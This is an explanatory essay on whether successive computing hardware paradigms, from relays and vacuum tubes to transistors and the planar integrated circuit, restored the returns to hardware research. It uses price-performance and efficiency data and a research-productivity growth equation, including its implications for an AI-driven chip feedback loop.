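# Successive computing hardware paradigms and whether new ones restore the returns to research

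## What a computing paradigm is and what it would mean for one to reset returns

A digital computer is a very large collection of switches that turn one another on and off. Engineers have made those switches in several different ways. Some machines of the late 1930s and early 1940s used relays, in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact. Vacuum tubes, which control a stream of electrons inside an evacuated glass bulb, took over during the 1940s and switched far faster because they had no moving parts. From the mid-1950s designers turned to transistors, small pieces of semiconductor that do the same job as tubes without a heated filament. The 1960s brought the integrated circuit, in which many transistors and their wiring are made on one chip of silicon. Almost every computer today still uses integrated circuits.

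Computing became trillions of times cheaper as these technologies succeeded one another. One explanation is that the succession itself drove the improvement: each technology ran into difficulty, a new one replaced it, and the returns to hardware research recovered. If so, a successor to the silicon chip could restore them again. Whether the history supports this explanation depends on what counts as a new technology and what it means for returns to recover.

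### Paradigms and sub-paradigms

A computing paradigm is a way of building computing elements based on a distinct physical principle or manufacturing method. The vacuum tube counts as a paradigm because of its physics, and the integrated circuit because of how it is made. The transistors in an integrated circuit work much as separate transistors do, but a factory prints them all at once, whereas workers used to assemble separate transistors one by one. A sub-paradigm is a major change of material, structure or tool within a paradigm. The move from flat transistors to ones shaped like an upright fin is an example, because chipmakers still used silicon and printed whole circuits.

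Where one paradigm ends and the next begins is partly a choice. The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, divided the history into seven stages: manual, mechanical, electromechanical, relay, vacuum tube, transistor and microprocessor (a whole processor on one chip). *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* divides much the same history into four technologies: mechanical calculators, then computers based on vacuum tubes, on transistors and on integrated circuits. A 1970 computer with integrated circuits but no microprocessor belongs to the transistor stage in the first list and to the integrated-circuit group in the second. The first list gives six successions and the second gives three. If only new physics counted, there would have been no succession since the transistor replaced the vacuum tube. Any claim that paradigms follow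 one another regularly has to hold under these different ways of counting.

### How fast computing became cheaper

The same article contains the best long record of price-performance, meaning computation per inflation-adjusted dollar. Nordhaus collected price and performance figures for 253 devices. Those for 1945 to 1961 come largely from US Army technical manuals, and those up to 2003 from published compilations. The unit of performance is one person calculating by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Nordhaus rates machines from before the Second World War by how fast they add, because virtually all commercial machines then did only addition. He rates later machines with formulas that combine word length, memory and calculation time, and the most recent ones with standard suites of test programs. Cost includes operating expenses and the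 machine's price, which is spread over its life at a 10% real interest rate and 10% depreciation a year.

Joining several performance measures into one index could let errors build up, particularly over a trillion-fold change. As a check, Nordhaus had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the joined index's figure of 410 billion.

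The rates in the table are logarithmic, so a rate of 69% a year means that a dollar buys twice as much computation each year. Small logarithmic rates are close to ordinary percentage rates.

| Period | Fall in the cost of computing (% a year, logarithmic) | Time for the cost to halve | Technologies in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1940s | about 3 | about 23 years | manual, mechanical, electromechanical |
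| 1945–1955 | 45 | 1.5 years | mainly vacuum tubes |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 1.6 years | vacuum tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 1.9 years | transistors; microprocessors from 1971 |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 3.2 years | transistors to 1979; microprocessors |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 0.9 years | microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 61 | 1.1 years | microprocessors |
| 1945–1980 as a whole | 37 | 1.9 years | vacuum tubes to microprocessors |
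| After 1980 as a whole | 64 | 1.1 years | mainly microprocessors |

According to a statistical test, the trend most likely broke in 1944, although the data cannot distinguish that year from those around it. This break is the clearest sign in the series that a paradigm change altered the pace of progress, because it coincides with the move from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. The early data are poor. Nordhaus considered the figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three. The pre-war rate of progress is also uncertain. The article's text puts it at about 3% a year, while its fitted trend gives 0.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But an error of a factor of three, spread over forty years, changes the yearly rate by less than three percentage points, which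 is far too little to explain the jump to 45% a year.

The later paradigm changes match the table much less well. The rate of progress barely changed when transistors replaced tubes. The slowest post-war period came just after the first microprocessor. Nordhaus places it in the 1970s, when progress ran at "only 22 percent per year!", but the fitted trend puts it in 1975–1985, and a second method shows a slowdown already in the 1960s. The article leaves the cause open. The fastest decade, 1985 to 1995, fell wholly within the microprocessor stage, and Nordhaus calls it "provocative" that such growth relied on "a largely unchanged core architecture". The effect of the integrated circuit cannot be isolated because the seven stages do not list it separately.

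### Prices since 2006

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the work to 2022, using prices and test scores for processor chips instead of whole computers. Their rates use logarithms to base 10, so multiplying them by 2.3 makes them comparable with the table. After that conversion, the cost of computing on central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose chips in most computers) fell by about 45% a year in 2000–2005, 21% in 2005–2015 and only 3% in 2015–2022. The 3% figure averages four kinds of test and somewhat overstates the stall. Costs rose on one test, the speed of a single scientific task, but still fell by 10 to 12% a year on the two that measure how much work a chip completes in a given time.

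Graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once and now do most AI work, slowed less. Coyle and Hampton put their yearly cost decline at about 33% before 2015 and 19% after. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015, since updated) agrees. It found that the cheapest hardware of about 2011 to 2017 was on course to improve tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 14 to 23% a year on the logarithmic scale.

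The pace has since picked up for chips made for AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on them bought 49% more performance each year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a logarithmic rate of about 40%. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. Part of the difference from the older figures comes from how performance is measured. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak number of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, to account for the low-precision numbers that AI programs use. The series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit arithmetic, so it may understate what modern AI gets from a chip. Neither measure includes the cost of electricity.

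A GPU uses the same kind of silicon transistors as a CPU but arranges them differently. The slowdown and the partial recovery therefore both happened within the integrated-circuit paradigm, like the acceleration of 1985.

### The growth equation

A price series shows what research achieved but not how much research it took. If costs fall twice as fast because twice as many people are working on them, the returns to research have not risen. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines research productivity as a technology's yearly growth rate divided by the research effort devoted to it. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving exponentially forever.

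The usual way to describe how research productivity changes is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note, economists have since applied it to particular technologies, computing hardware among them. It reads

g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, for instance computation per dollar, and g is its growth rate. S is research effort, counted in researchers or in spending divided by researchers' wages. The constant θ (theta) sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how growth changes when more people work at the same time. With λ = 1, twice the researchers produce twice the growth, and with a smaller λ they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder the next improvement becomes as the technology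 advances. Each doubling of A takes more effort than the one before if β is positive, and the same effort if β is zero.

The ratio r = λ/β summarises the returns to research. When S and A both grow at steady rates, g is constant, so the rise in S^λ must offset the fall in A^(−β). This happens when A grows r times as fast as S. Cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so r is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research doubles. For technology in the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes r about 0.3, so research must double more than three times to double the level of technology once.

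Returns to research look far better for chips. Bloom and colleagues report that chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. With λ = 1, those rates imply a β of roughly 0.2 and an r of about 5.

### Three things a new paradigm might do

In the equation, research productivity depends on A, regardless of which paradigm produced A. A new paradigm could enter the equation in three ways, which people often conflate when they speak loosely of a "fresh start".

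A new paradigm might produce a jump, a one-time rise in performance. Its first working version is, say, ten times better than the best of the old technology, and improvement continues from there with research no easier than before. It might instead return research productivity to its starting level, from which it would decline again, because the easy discoveries in the new field have not yet been made. In the equation, A would then measure improvement since the new paradigm began, so it would return to 1. Or the new paradigm might raise the ceiling, the best performance that physics allows, without making research any easier in the meantime.

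Suppose, for example, that λ = 1 and β = 0.2, and that a technology improves by 20 doublings, or about a million-fold. This takes forty years under Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Research productivity has by then fallen by a factor of 2^(20 × 0.2) = 2^4 = 16. If a new paradigm then raises A tenfold, the technology is better, but research productivity falls by a further factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, to roughly a twenty-fifth of its original value. A full restart would instead reverse the whole 16-fold fall.

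The difference in total effort is just as large. If the research behind the first 20 doublings is one unit, the equation implies that the next 20 require 16 units if nothing changes. A tenfold jump at the start reduces that by 4%, to 15.4 units, while a full restart reduces it to one unit.

The equation as written lets A rise without limit, so representing a ceiling requires another factor. One simple choice is to multiply the right-hand side by (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. When A is a thousandth of K, this factor is almost exactly 1, and raising K has no noticeable effect on growth. When A is 90% of K, the factor is 0.1. A new paradigm that raises K tenfold would then increase the factor to 0.91, and the same research would produce about nine times the growth.

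A reset is a lasting rise in research productivity that a new paradigm causes. A restart is a reset, but a jump is not. A higher ceiling acts as a reset only if the old paradigm was already close to its limit, so it matters whether each new technology arrived before or after its predecessor stalled. A restart can also be partial if the new technology keeps some of the old one's hard problems along with its tools.

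Bloom and colleagues consider the same idea for the whole economy. They argue that if the invention of new product lines (steam power, then electricity, then the semiconductor) made up for falling research productivity within each line, overall research productivity would be constant. Instead, they find that it has fallen by a factor of 41 in the United States since the 1930s. This is strong evidence against complete and regular resets across the economy. It is much weaker evidence against a reset in one technology at one moment, since a reset in computing around 1945 could easily be too small to see in a national average.

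Detecting such a reset requires a count of research effort, and Erdil and colleagues explain why that is hard to get. A narrow count includes only people who work on the technology itself, while a broad one includes everyone in the wider field. The choice matters most when a field is new, because a narrow count starts from almost nothing. If one divides the transistor's early progress by the handful of people then working on transistors, research productivity looks enormous. Also counting the semiconductor and radar researchers whose results they used may remove much of the apparent reset. The 1944 break has the same weakness, because the price series has no matching count of researchers.

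### Why the answer matters for AI-driven hardware progress

If AI systems come to do the work of chip designers, better chips will mean more and better AI researchers, who will design better chips in turn. In the simplest form of this chip technology feedback loop, S grows in proportion to A, and the growth equation becomes g = θ · A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up as the technology improves if λ exceeds β (r above 1), and slows down if λ is below β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) derives the same condition for AI software, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends such loops to several research sectors at once.

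With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the loop accelerates even without a new paradigm, as long as the ceiling is far away. A full restart after 20 doublings would immediately make it run 16 times faster. A tenfold jump in computing power would help more here than with a fixed number of human researchers, because it would also supply ten times the research effort. Each unit of effort would achieve less, but growth would still be about six times faster. If silicon is near its ceiling and no new paradigm raises that ceiling, the loop stops early however many AI researchers it has.

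## Relays, vacuum tubes and the first transistor computers, 1937 to 1960

Between the late 1930s and 1960, computer designers changed the physics of their basic switch twice, from relays to vacuum tubes and then from tubes to transistors. If a new physical principle can restore the returns to research, the effect should be visible in these two changes.

A switch in a computer must let one electrical signal turn another on or off, and its output must be strong enough to operate several more switches. Otherwise the signal would fade after a few steps.

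In a relay, current turns a coil of wire into a magnet, which pulls a springy metal arm against a contact and closes a second circuit. Because the arm has mass, it takes some thousandths of a second to move, however good the coil is. The contacts also wear and collect dirt.

In a vacuum tube, a heated electrode releases electrons and a positively charged plate attracts them. A wire grid sits between the two, and a small negative voltage on the grid stops the flow. Only electrons move, so a tube can switch in a millionth of a second or less. The main limit on its speed is the time needed to charge its metal parts and the wiring. The heater uses power even when the tube is idle, and the heat limits how tightly designers can pack tubes. A tube fails when the heater burns out or the electrode no longer releases enough electrons.

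A transistor does the same work inside a solid crystal. Silicon or germanium with traces of one kind of impurity has spare electrons (n-type). With another kind, it has holes, which are gaps left by missing electrons and behave like positive charges (p-type). The junction transistor has a thin p-type layer between two n-type ones. A small voltage on the middle layer lets electrons enter it from one side, and most of them cross to the other side before they meet a hole. The transistor needs no heater or vacuum, and little in it wears out. Its speed depends on how long the electrons take to cross, so faster transistors need thinner layers and purer crystals. Heat frees extra charges in the crystal, so a transistor is more sensitive to temperature than a tube.

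### Relay computers and ENIAC

In 1937 George Stibitz, a mathematician at AT&T's research arm, Bell Telephone Laboratories, built a small adding circuit from telephone relays. In 1941 the engineer Konrad Zuse finished the Z3 in Berlin. It was a programmable computer with more than 2,000 relays. It performed about five steps a second and took 0.8 seconds to add and about three seconds to multiply.

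The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, a tube computer, for the US Army, and the War Department announced it in February 1946. ENIAC added in 0.2 milliseconds and multiplied in about three milliseconds, making it about 4,000 times faster than the relay machine at addition and 1,000 times faster at multiplication. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009) similarly estimate in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* that relay machines were roughly a thousand times slower than ENIAC.

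Progress in relay computers had little time to stall, because fewer than ten years separate Stibitz's relay adder from ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes. The relay itself was a mature telephone part, already near its limit because its moving arm restricted how fast it could switch. The vacuum tube was not a new response to a slowdown in relay computing, since Lee de Forest had invented the three-electrode tube in 1906, long before anyone built a relay computer.

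Designers held back because they doubted that thousands of tubes could work together for long. If tubes last 10,000 hours on average, a machine with ENIAC's 17,468 tubes loses one about every 34 minutes. ENIAC's engineers ran the tubes well below their rated voltage, and its chief engineer, J. Presper Eckert, later recalled a failure about every two days. War also changed who paid for computers. According to BRL's *Analysis and Trends* (1961), part of a survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, the military could not wait for commercial demand to produce them. The break that Nordhaus found in price-performance around 1944 thus coincides with a surge in military funding as well as the adoption of vacuum tubes.

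### Whether tube computers stalled

Koomey and colleagues provide the best evidence on the tube years. They measured efficiency as computations per kilowatt-hour at full load. They took speeds from Nordhaus's index and extended it to 36 more machines by scaling from other performance ratings. They excluded computers without measured power figures, because estimating power would have added more error than scaling speed did. This left 76 machines from 1946 to 2009, and they fitted trend lines to the logarithm of efficiency. The table shows a few of the early machines.

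| Machine | Year | Switching elements | Power (kW) | Speed (ENIAC = 1) | Computations per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1946 | 17,468 tubes | 150 | 1 | 437 |
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | 5,200 tubes | 127 | 10 | 5,400 |
| IBM 704 | 1956 | 5,000 tubes | 75 | 350 | 305,000 |
| UNIVAC 1105 | 1958 | 8,200 tubes, 1,100 transistors | 160 | 270 | 111,000 |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 20,000 transistors | 28 | 3,700 | 8.6 million |
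| IBM 1620 | 1960 | 3,300 transistors | 2 | 4 | 120,000 |
| IBM Stretch | 1961 | 200,000 transistors | 100 | 27,000 | 17.4 million |

From 1946 to 1958, efficiency doubled every 1.35 years, faster than the average of 1.57 years for the whole period to 2009, so tube computers as a class were not stalling when transistors arrived. The estimate is imprecise, since it rests on ten machines and has a 95% confidence range of 0.9 to 2.4 years.

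Lower power use per tube contributed little to this gain in energy efficiency. Dividing each machine's power by its number of tubes gives about 9 watts for ENIAC, 24 for UNIVAC I, 15 for the IBM 704 and 20 for the UNIVAC 1105. There is no downward trend, although these figures include memory and other equipment, which could obscure some improvement in the tubes. The gain came from more computation per tube, with the IBM 704 doing about 1,200 times as much as ENIAC.

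Much of that came from better memory. ENIAC used thousands of tubes to store twenty ten-digit numbers. Later designers stored data as sound pulses in mercury, then as charges on the screen of a cathode ray tube, and then in magnetic cores, small rings that hold one bit each. BRL rated storage by dividing its capacity in bits by the time needed to access an item. Relay storage scores between 10^4 and 10^5, ENIAC's tubes about 10^6.3, and the best core memories above 10^12.

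Computers also used semiconductor diodes alongside tubes well before they used transistors. Networks of diodes, which pass current in only one direction, can carry out logical operations, but they weaken the signal, so these computers still needed tubes to amplify it. SEAC, which the US National Bureau of Standards put into operation in 1950, had 10,500 germanium diodes and only 747 tubes, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*. The arithmetic unit of the IBM 709, a late tube machine, had 14,500 diodes and 2,000 tubes, as listed in BRL's *IBM 709* (1961). Diodes and magnetic cores complemented the tube without replacing it, and they kept tube computers improving.

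Tubes improved as components in the 1950s, though the evidence is patchier. The economist Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, reported substantial improvements since 1948, many of them probably a response to competition from the transistor. Tube sales in dollars were still roughly double those of transistors when he wrote. American Heritage's *1947 fifty years ago* notes that the transistors in the hearing aids of 1953 were no smaller than the tubes they replaced. In 1959 the American company RCA introduced the nuvistor, a metal-and-ceramic tube about as big as a thimble. This is hard to reconcile with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's account, in which tubes gave way because engineers could shrink them no further.

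Heat and failures were a more serious obstacle, because both grow with the number of tubes. With ENIAC's power use and failure rate per tube, a vacuum-tube machine with as many switches as IBM's Stretch would have drawn about 1.7 megawatts and lost a tube about every four hours. Tubes were approaching a limit on machine size while average progress was still fast.

### Why designers bought a dearer switch

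Bell Laboratories announced the first transistor, the point-contact type, in 1948 and the junction transistor in 1951. Early transistors were handmade and unreliable. Nelson writes that a slammed door could change how they behaved. According to PBS's *The First Transistorized Computer* (1999), a transistor cost about $20 in 1954, while a vacuum tube cost about $1.

That price difference mattered less than it seems. In *Checking Features*, part of the Army's first computer survey, Weik (1955) put the price of a complete computer at $100 to $200 per tube, but warned that the figure was very rough. The tube itself was about 1% of the cost. The rest went on things such as power supplies, memory and cabinets, and some of these became cheaper because transistors ran cooler than tubes. Transistors for hearing aids also cost more than tubes, but users recovered the difference in a few months through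 lower battery use.

A group at Manchester University demonstrated a prototype transistor computer with 92 transistors and 550 diodes in November 1953. Bell Laboratories followed in 1954 with TRADIC, built for the US Air Force. TRADIC had 700 to 800 transistors and over 10,000 diodes, a mix similar to SEAC's but with transistors in place of tubes. It used less than 100 watts, while Weik lists SEAC at 15 kilowatts. Only part of that gap is due to the transistor, because SEAC was a complete general-purpose computer with far more memory.

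Early transistors were no faster than tubes. PBS reports that TRADIC performed a million logical operations a second, slightly slower than the tube computers of its day. In 1953 the electronics company Philco developed the first type of transistor that could match tubes for speed, according to History of Information's *The So-Called "Second Generation" of Computers are Introduced*. By April 1956, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had a computer running at five million steps a second with Philco's transistors.

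Transistors also had competitors. History of Computer Communications describes government-funded work on gas-filled tubes and magnetic amplifiers. A magnetic amplifier uses coils on an iron or ferrite core to let one current control another. The computer maker Remington Rand pursued magnetic amplifiers hardest. Its UNIVAC Solid State of 1957 used 3,000 of them for its main logic, along with 700 transistors and 20 tubes.

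Computers then moved to transistors quickly. In 1955 Weik found transistors in only three of 84 American computing systems, and one of the three was still a model. By 1960, new designs used transistors throughout.

### One design in tubes and in transistors

IBM sold nearly the same computer with vacuum tubes and with transistors. The transistor 7090 ran programs written for the tube 709 and replaced it after about a year. In *7090 Data Processing System* (1959), IBM promised at least five times the internal speed of the 709, with up to 70% less power and air conditioning. Together these figures mean up to about 17 times as much computation per unit of energy.

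The 7090 was faster than the 709 partly because of its faster core memory, not only because of its transistors. An addition took two memory cycles on both machines, which was 24 microseconds on the 709 and 4.8 on the 7090. Addition therefore became five times faster, as did the core memory. Multiplication and division, which depend more on the arithmetic circuits, became about seven times faster.

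The gain per dollar was smaller. The tube-based IBM 709 started at $2.6 million (Computer History Wiki, *IBM 709*) and the transistor-based IBM 7090 at $2.9 million (Computer History Wiki, *IBM 7090*). The 7090 was five times as fast, so a dollar bought about 4.5 times as much computation. IBM announced the two machines about two years apart, and Nordhaus's trend for those years would have given a factor of about 2.4. The transistor therefore raised IBM's price-performance to roughly twice what the trend predicted.

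Larger machines account for much of the trend. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* reworks data that Kenneth Knight collected in the 1960s on speeds and rental prices. At any given speed, a dollar rented about 15% more machine time each year between 1953 and 1961, about a third of the pace in Nordhaus's series. But paying twice the rent for a faster machine bought roughly four times the computation or more, a pattern known at the time as Grosch's law. A switch that let designers build bigger computers could therefore cut the cost of computing even while the switch itself was expensive.

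### A jump in efficiency

Koomey and colleagues fitted separate trends to the years of the changeover and to those after it.

| Period | Machines | Doubling time of computations per kWh (years) | 95% range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1958 | 10 | 1.35 | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| 1958–1963 | 19 | 1.18 | 0.6 to about 460 |
| 1963–1981 | 5 | 1.55 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 1981–2009 | 45 | 1.53 | 1.4 to 1.6 |

They summarise the trend as efficiency rising fastest during the changeover and then more slowly. The ranges overlap so widely that neither change of pace is certain. The slower period is also a poor guide to computers built from separate transistors, because only two of its five machines, the Honeywell 1800 of 1963 and the PDP-8 of 1965, were of that kind. The other three, the latest of which was the IBM PC, used integrated circuits.

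All thirteen machines in the sample for 1959 to 1961 used transistors, but the most and least efficient differ by about two orders of magnitude. The least efficient was IBM's small, slow 1620, and the most efficient was its huge Stretch. The 1620 was also less efficient than the tube-based 704 of four years earlier, so a computer's design and size could matter more than whether it used transistors or tubes.

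Extending the 1946–1958 trend line to 1960 gives a better estimate of the transistor's effect. On that trend, a 1960 machine would have performed about 360,000 computations per kilowatt-hour. The median of the thirteen machines was 3.2 million, about nine times as many. This agrees well with the estimate by Koomey and colleagues that a transistor logic gate used about a tenth of the power of a tube gate. At the earlier pace, a ninefold gain would have taken a little over four years.

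The lead did not grow afterwards. Extending the same line to 1981 gives 17 billion computations per kilowatt-hour, while the IBM PC of that year achieved 12.6 billion. A line through ten machines is weak support for a forecast 23 years out, but the pattern looks like a jump followed by progress at the old pace or slightly slower. There is no sign of the lasting acceleration that a reset would bring if research effort stayed the same.

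### Counting the research behind the transistor

Research effort changed, and for the transistor it is unusually hard to count. Nelson traced the invention in detail. Radio engineers used semiconductor crystals as detectors early in the century and returned to them in the 1930s because ordinary tubes worked badly at high frequencies. The physicist A. H. Wilson published a quantum theory of semiconductors in 1931. During World War II, researchers at Bell Laboratories and Purdue University worked on germanium and silicon for radar, and learned to make very pure crystals and add exact amounts of impurities.

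Bell's own project began after this, in 1946. William Shockley wanted to control the current in a crystal with an outside electric field, but the device failed. While investigating why, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a piece of germanium and unexpectedly found that this arrangement amplified signals. Explaining that result led Shockley to the junction transistor, which he worked out on paper before anyone built one.

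About thirteen people played a major part, at one time or another, in the work that led to the transistor. The wider solid-state group had a budget of about half a million dollars a year, and probably less than half of its members worked on semiconductors. On that basis, the two years of work up to the discovery cost less than half a million dollars, a fraction of the price of one IBM 709. Counting only this spending makes the transistor's research productivity look very high.

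A wider count would add the radar work, the crystal-making, the theory and the development after 1948, on which Bell Laboratories alone spent more than it had on the original project. A count restricted to computer research would include almost none of this, since Bell was looking for better telephone equipment and the early project reports do not mention amplifiers. The tube and the relay also came to computing from other industries, radio and the telephone, so much of the apparent gain from each new switch came from research that other industries had already paid for.

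Equipment spending is only a rough indication of how total computer research effort changed, because buying equipment is not research. BRL puts American investment in computing equipment at $10 million a year in 1953, $100 million in 1956 and over $1 billion by about 1961. In Nordhaus's series, the rate of progress hardly changed with the switch to transistors. If research effort grew even a tenth as much as equipment spending, it rose about tenfold while the rate of progress stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by about 90% during the switch.

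## The planar process and the integrated circuit, 1957 to 1980

By the late 1950s designers could plan computers far larger than anyone could build reliably, because workers still joined the parts by hand. ENIAC had about 500,000 hand-soldered joints, according to Hackaday's *How the Integrated Circuit Came to Be* (2017), which corrects the often repeated figure of five million. Transistors still had to be joined to the rest of the circuit, since each one has three leads.

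As with tubes, failures increase in proportion to the number of joints. Even if a joint lasts 100 million hours on average, a machine with five million of them loses one every 20 hours. Jack Morton, a vice-president of Bell Laboratories, called this the "tyranny of numbers". Phipps (2008), in *Need for miniaturization and invention of the silicon integrated circuit*, recalls the reasoning behind the phrase. Every terminal joined different materials made by loosely controlled processes, and any of these joints could fail. Hand soldering also slowed production and raised costs (Los Angeles Times, 2000).

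### How the planar process works

The solution grew out of an attempt to fix a faulty transistor. In 1958 Fairchild Semiconductor, a new Californian company, began selling silicon mesa transistors, whose stacked layers formed a small flat-topped hill. The junctions, the boundaries between n-type and p-type silicon where a transistor controls current, were exposed at the edges of the hill, so specks of dust and solder inside the metal can could short-circuit them. IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution* describes Fairchild workers tapping the cans with pencil erasers and discarding any transistor that failed.

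Jean Hoerni, a physicist and co-founder of the company, had written down a remedy in December 1957. Silicon grows a glassy layer of oxide when heated, and manufacturers used this layer as a stencil and then removed it because they thought it was dirty. Hoerni proposed leaving it in place to protect the junctions. The resulting planar process works on a thin slice of silicon called a wafer:

1. Workers heat the wafer in a furnace until a layer of silicon dioxide, an excellent insulator, covers it.
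2. They coat the oxide with a light-sensitive resin and shine light through a mask, a photographic plate that carries the pattern. Acid then cuts openings in the oxide where the pattern requires them. This step is photolithography.
3. They heat the wafer again with an impurity such as boron or phosphorus. Its atoms diffuse into the silicon through the openings and make it p-type or n-type there. Because the atoms also spread sideways, each junction meets the surface underneath the oxide, which seals it.
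4. They repeat these steps with further masks to form one region inside another.
5. They open small contact holes, coat the wafer with aluminium, and etch away all of the metal except the contacts.

Hoerni's design needed four masks instead of the mesa's three, and at first only a few transistors in every hundred worked. But the working ones leaked as little as 1% as much current as a mesa transistor. Hoerni demonstrated one in March 1959, and Fairchild began selling them in April 1960. One pass through the manufacturing process produced hundreds of transistors, all with their contacts on the same face of the wafer.

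### What Kilby and Noyce each contributed

Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments in Dallas, proposed making every part of a circuit from semiconductor. Most engineers trying to shrink circuits used the best material for each part, and then had to join the parts. Semiconductor makes rather poor resistors and capacitors, but Kilby (2000) explains in *Turning Potential into Realities* that using it for everything meant a whole circuit could be made in one piece. He wrote down the idea in July 1958. On 12 September, a sliver of germanium containing a transistor, a capacitor and resistors produced a steady oscillation at 1.3 million cycles a second. His design kept the conventional circuit elements, so equipment designers could go on using what they already knew, but fine wires attached by hand still connected the parts.

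Robert Noyce, another Fairchild co-founder, saw in January 1959 that Hoerni's oxide made these wires unnecessary. Metal strips could run across the oxide without touching the silicon below, and photolithography could print them just as it printed the transistors. The components, which Kilby had already put into one piece of material, would no longer have to be connected by hand. Noyce also proposed extra junctions to stop current from leaking between components.

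A Fairchild team tested a working chip with four transistors and five resistors in May 1960, and the company began selling its first chips in March 1961. Texas Instruments followed more than six months later, using the planar process under licence.

Many engineers doubted that chips could ever be profitable. Kilby recalled that fewer than 10% of the transistors made at the time worked properly. If faults occurred at random, only about one in 10,000 chips with four transistors would work.

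### Moore's cost curve

Whether chips could be profitable depended on how the cost per component changed as chips held more components. Gordon Moore, Fairchild's head of research, described this relationship in 1965. Some costs, such as packaging, are about the same for simple and complex chips, so adding components lowers these costs per component. But a single bad component can ruin a chip, so adding components also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

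A simple formula shows both effects. Suppose that making, testing and packaging a chip costs F dollars whatever its size, and that each component has a chance d of being faulty. A chip with n components works only if all of them do, which happens with probability (1 − d)^n, so

cost per working component = F / [n × (1 − d)^n]

The table sets F at $10 and compares two levels of processing quality.

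| Components per chip | Yield with 2% faulty | Cost per component | Yield with 0.1% faulty | Cost per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | $10.20 | 99.9% | $10.01 |
| 10 | 82% | $1.22 | 99% | $1.01 |
| 50 | 36% | $0.55 | 95% | $0.21 |
| 100 | 13% | $0.75 | 90% | $0.11 |
| 200 | 1.8% | $2.84 | 82% | $0.06 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | millions of dollars | 37% | $0.03 |
| 5,000 | zero | – | 0.7% | $0.30 |

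The cost per component is lowest when a chip has about 1/d components, where d is the fault rate. On smaller chips the manufacturer spends too much on packaging for each component, and on larger ones too much is lost to chips that don't work. Reducing the fault rate from 2% to 0.1% raises the cheapest size from 50 components to 1,000 and makes each component about twenty times cheaper.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that the cost per component was in practice lowest on a chip with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. The formula gives a larger saving because it assumes that a bigger chip costs no more to make. Moore's *1995 SPIE Speech* put the lowest-cost number for 1962 at about ten components.

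The forecast that followed, a doubling every year to 65,000 components by 1975, rested on a graph with only four real chips, which Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, lists as having 8, 16, 32 and 64 components. The forecast still held for the decade. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had risen about 65,000-fold, while the printed lines had narrowed from 25 micrometres to 5. Lines five times finer fit only 25 times as many components into the same area. The rest of the gain came from larger chips and from layouts that wasted less space.

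In 1965, packaging cost so much more than the silicon inside that manufacturers had little reason to improve yields. Moore argued in an article that year that they could raise yields as far as was worthwhile without fundamental research or even new processes, since "only the engineering effort is needed". His account fits a field that still had easy discoveries ahead of it.

### Whether discrete transistors had stalled

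In 1961, discrete (separately packaged) transistors were still a better buy than chips. The first chips were slow, replaced only a few parts each and cost many times as much as the discrete transistors that did the same work, according to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*. That year Texas Instruments built a demonstration computer for the US Air Force in which 587 chips replaced 8,500 separate parts, or about 14 parts per chip. Even after this demonstration, Phipps recalls, military contractors were slow to commit to chips.

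The customers who did commit cared more about size, weight and reliability than about price. Moore reported from the Apollo programme that a whole chip failed no more often than the best single transistor. Replacing 14 parts with one chip therefore removed most of the places where a fault could start. Each Apollo guidance computer used about 4,000 chips. The programme had used 200,000 by 1965, at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Legacy of Fairchild* (2017). The Minuteman II missile programme was the other large early customer. History of Computer Communications puts the government's share of chip shipments at 100% in 1962 and 37% in 1968.

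Meanwhile, discrete transistors were improving quickly. Kilby gives a price of about $10 for a transistor in 1958, and Texas Instruments reached its target of $2.50 in 1963. In July 1961, four months after chips went on sale, Fairchild introduced the first silicon transistor to switch faster than germanium ones. Control Data, a maker of scientific computers, put 600,000 discrete transistors into each 6600, which remained the fastest computer in the world for five years. In 1964 Control Data ordered more than ten million transistors from Fairchild, one of the largest orders the semiconductor industry had received.

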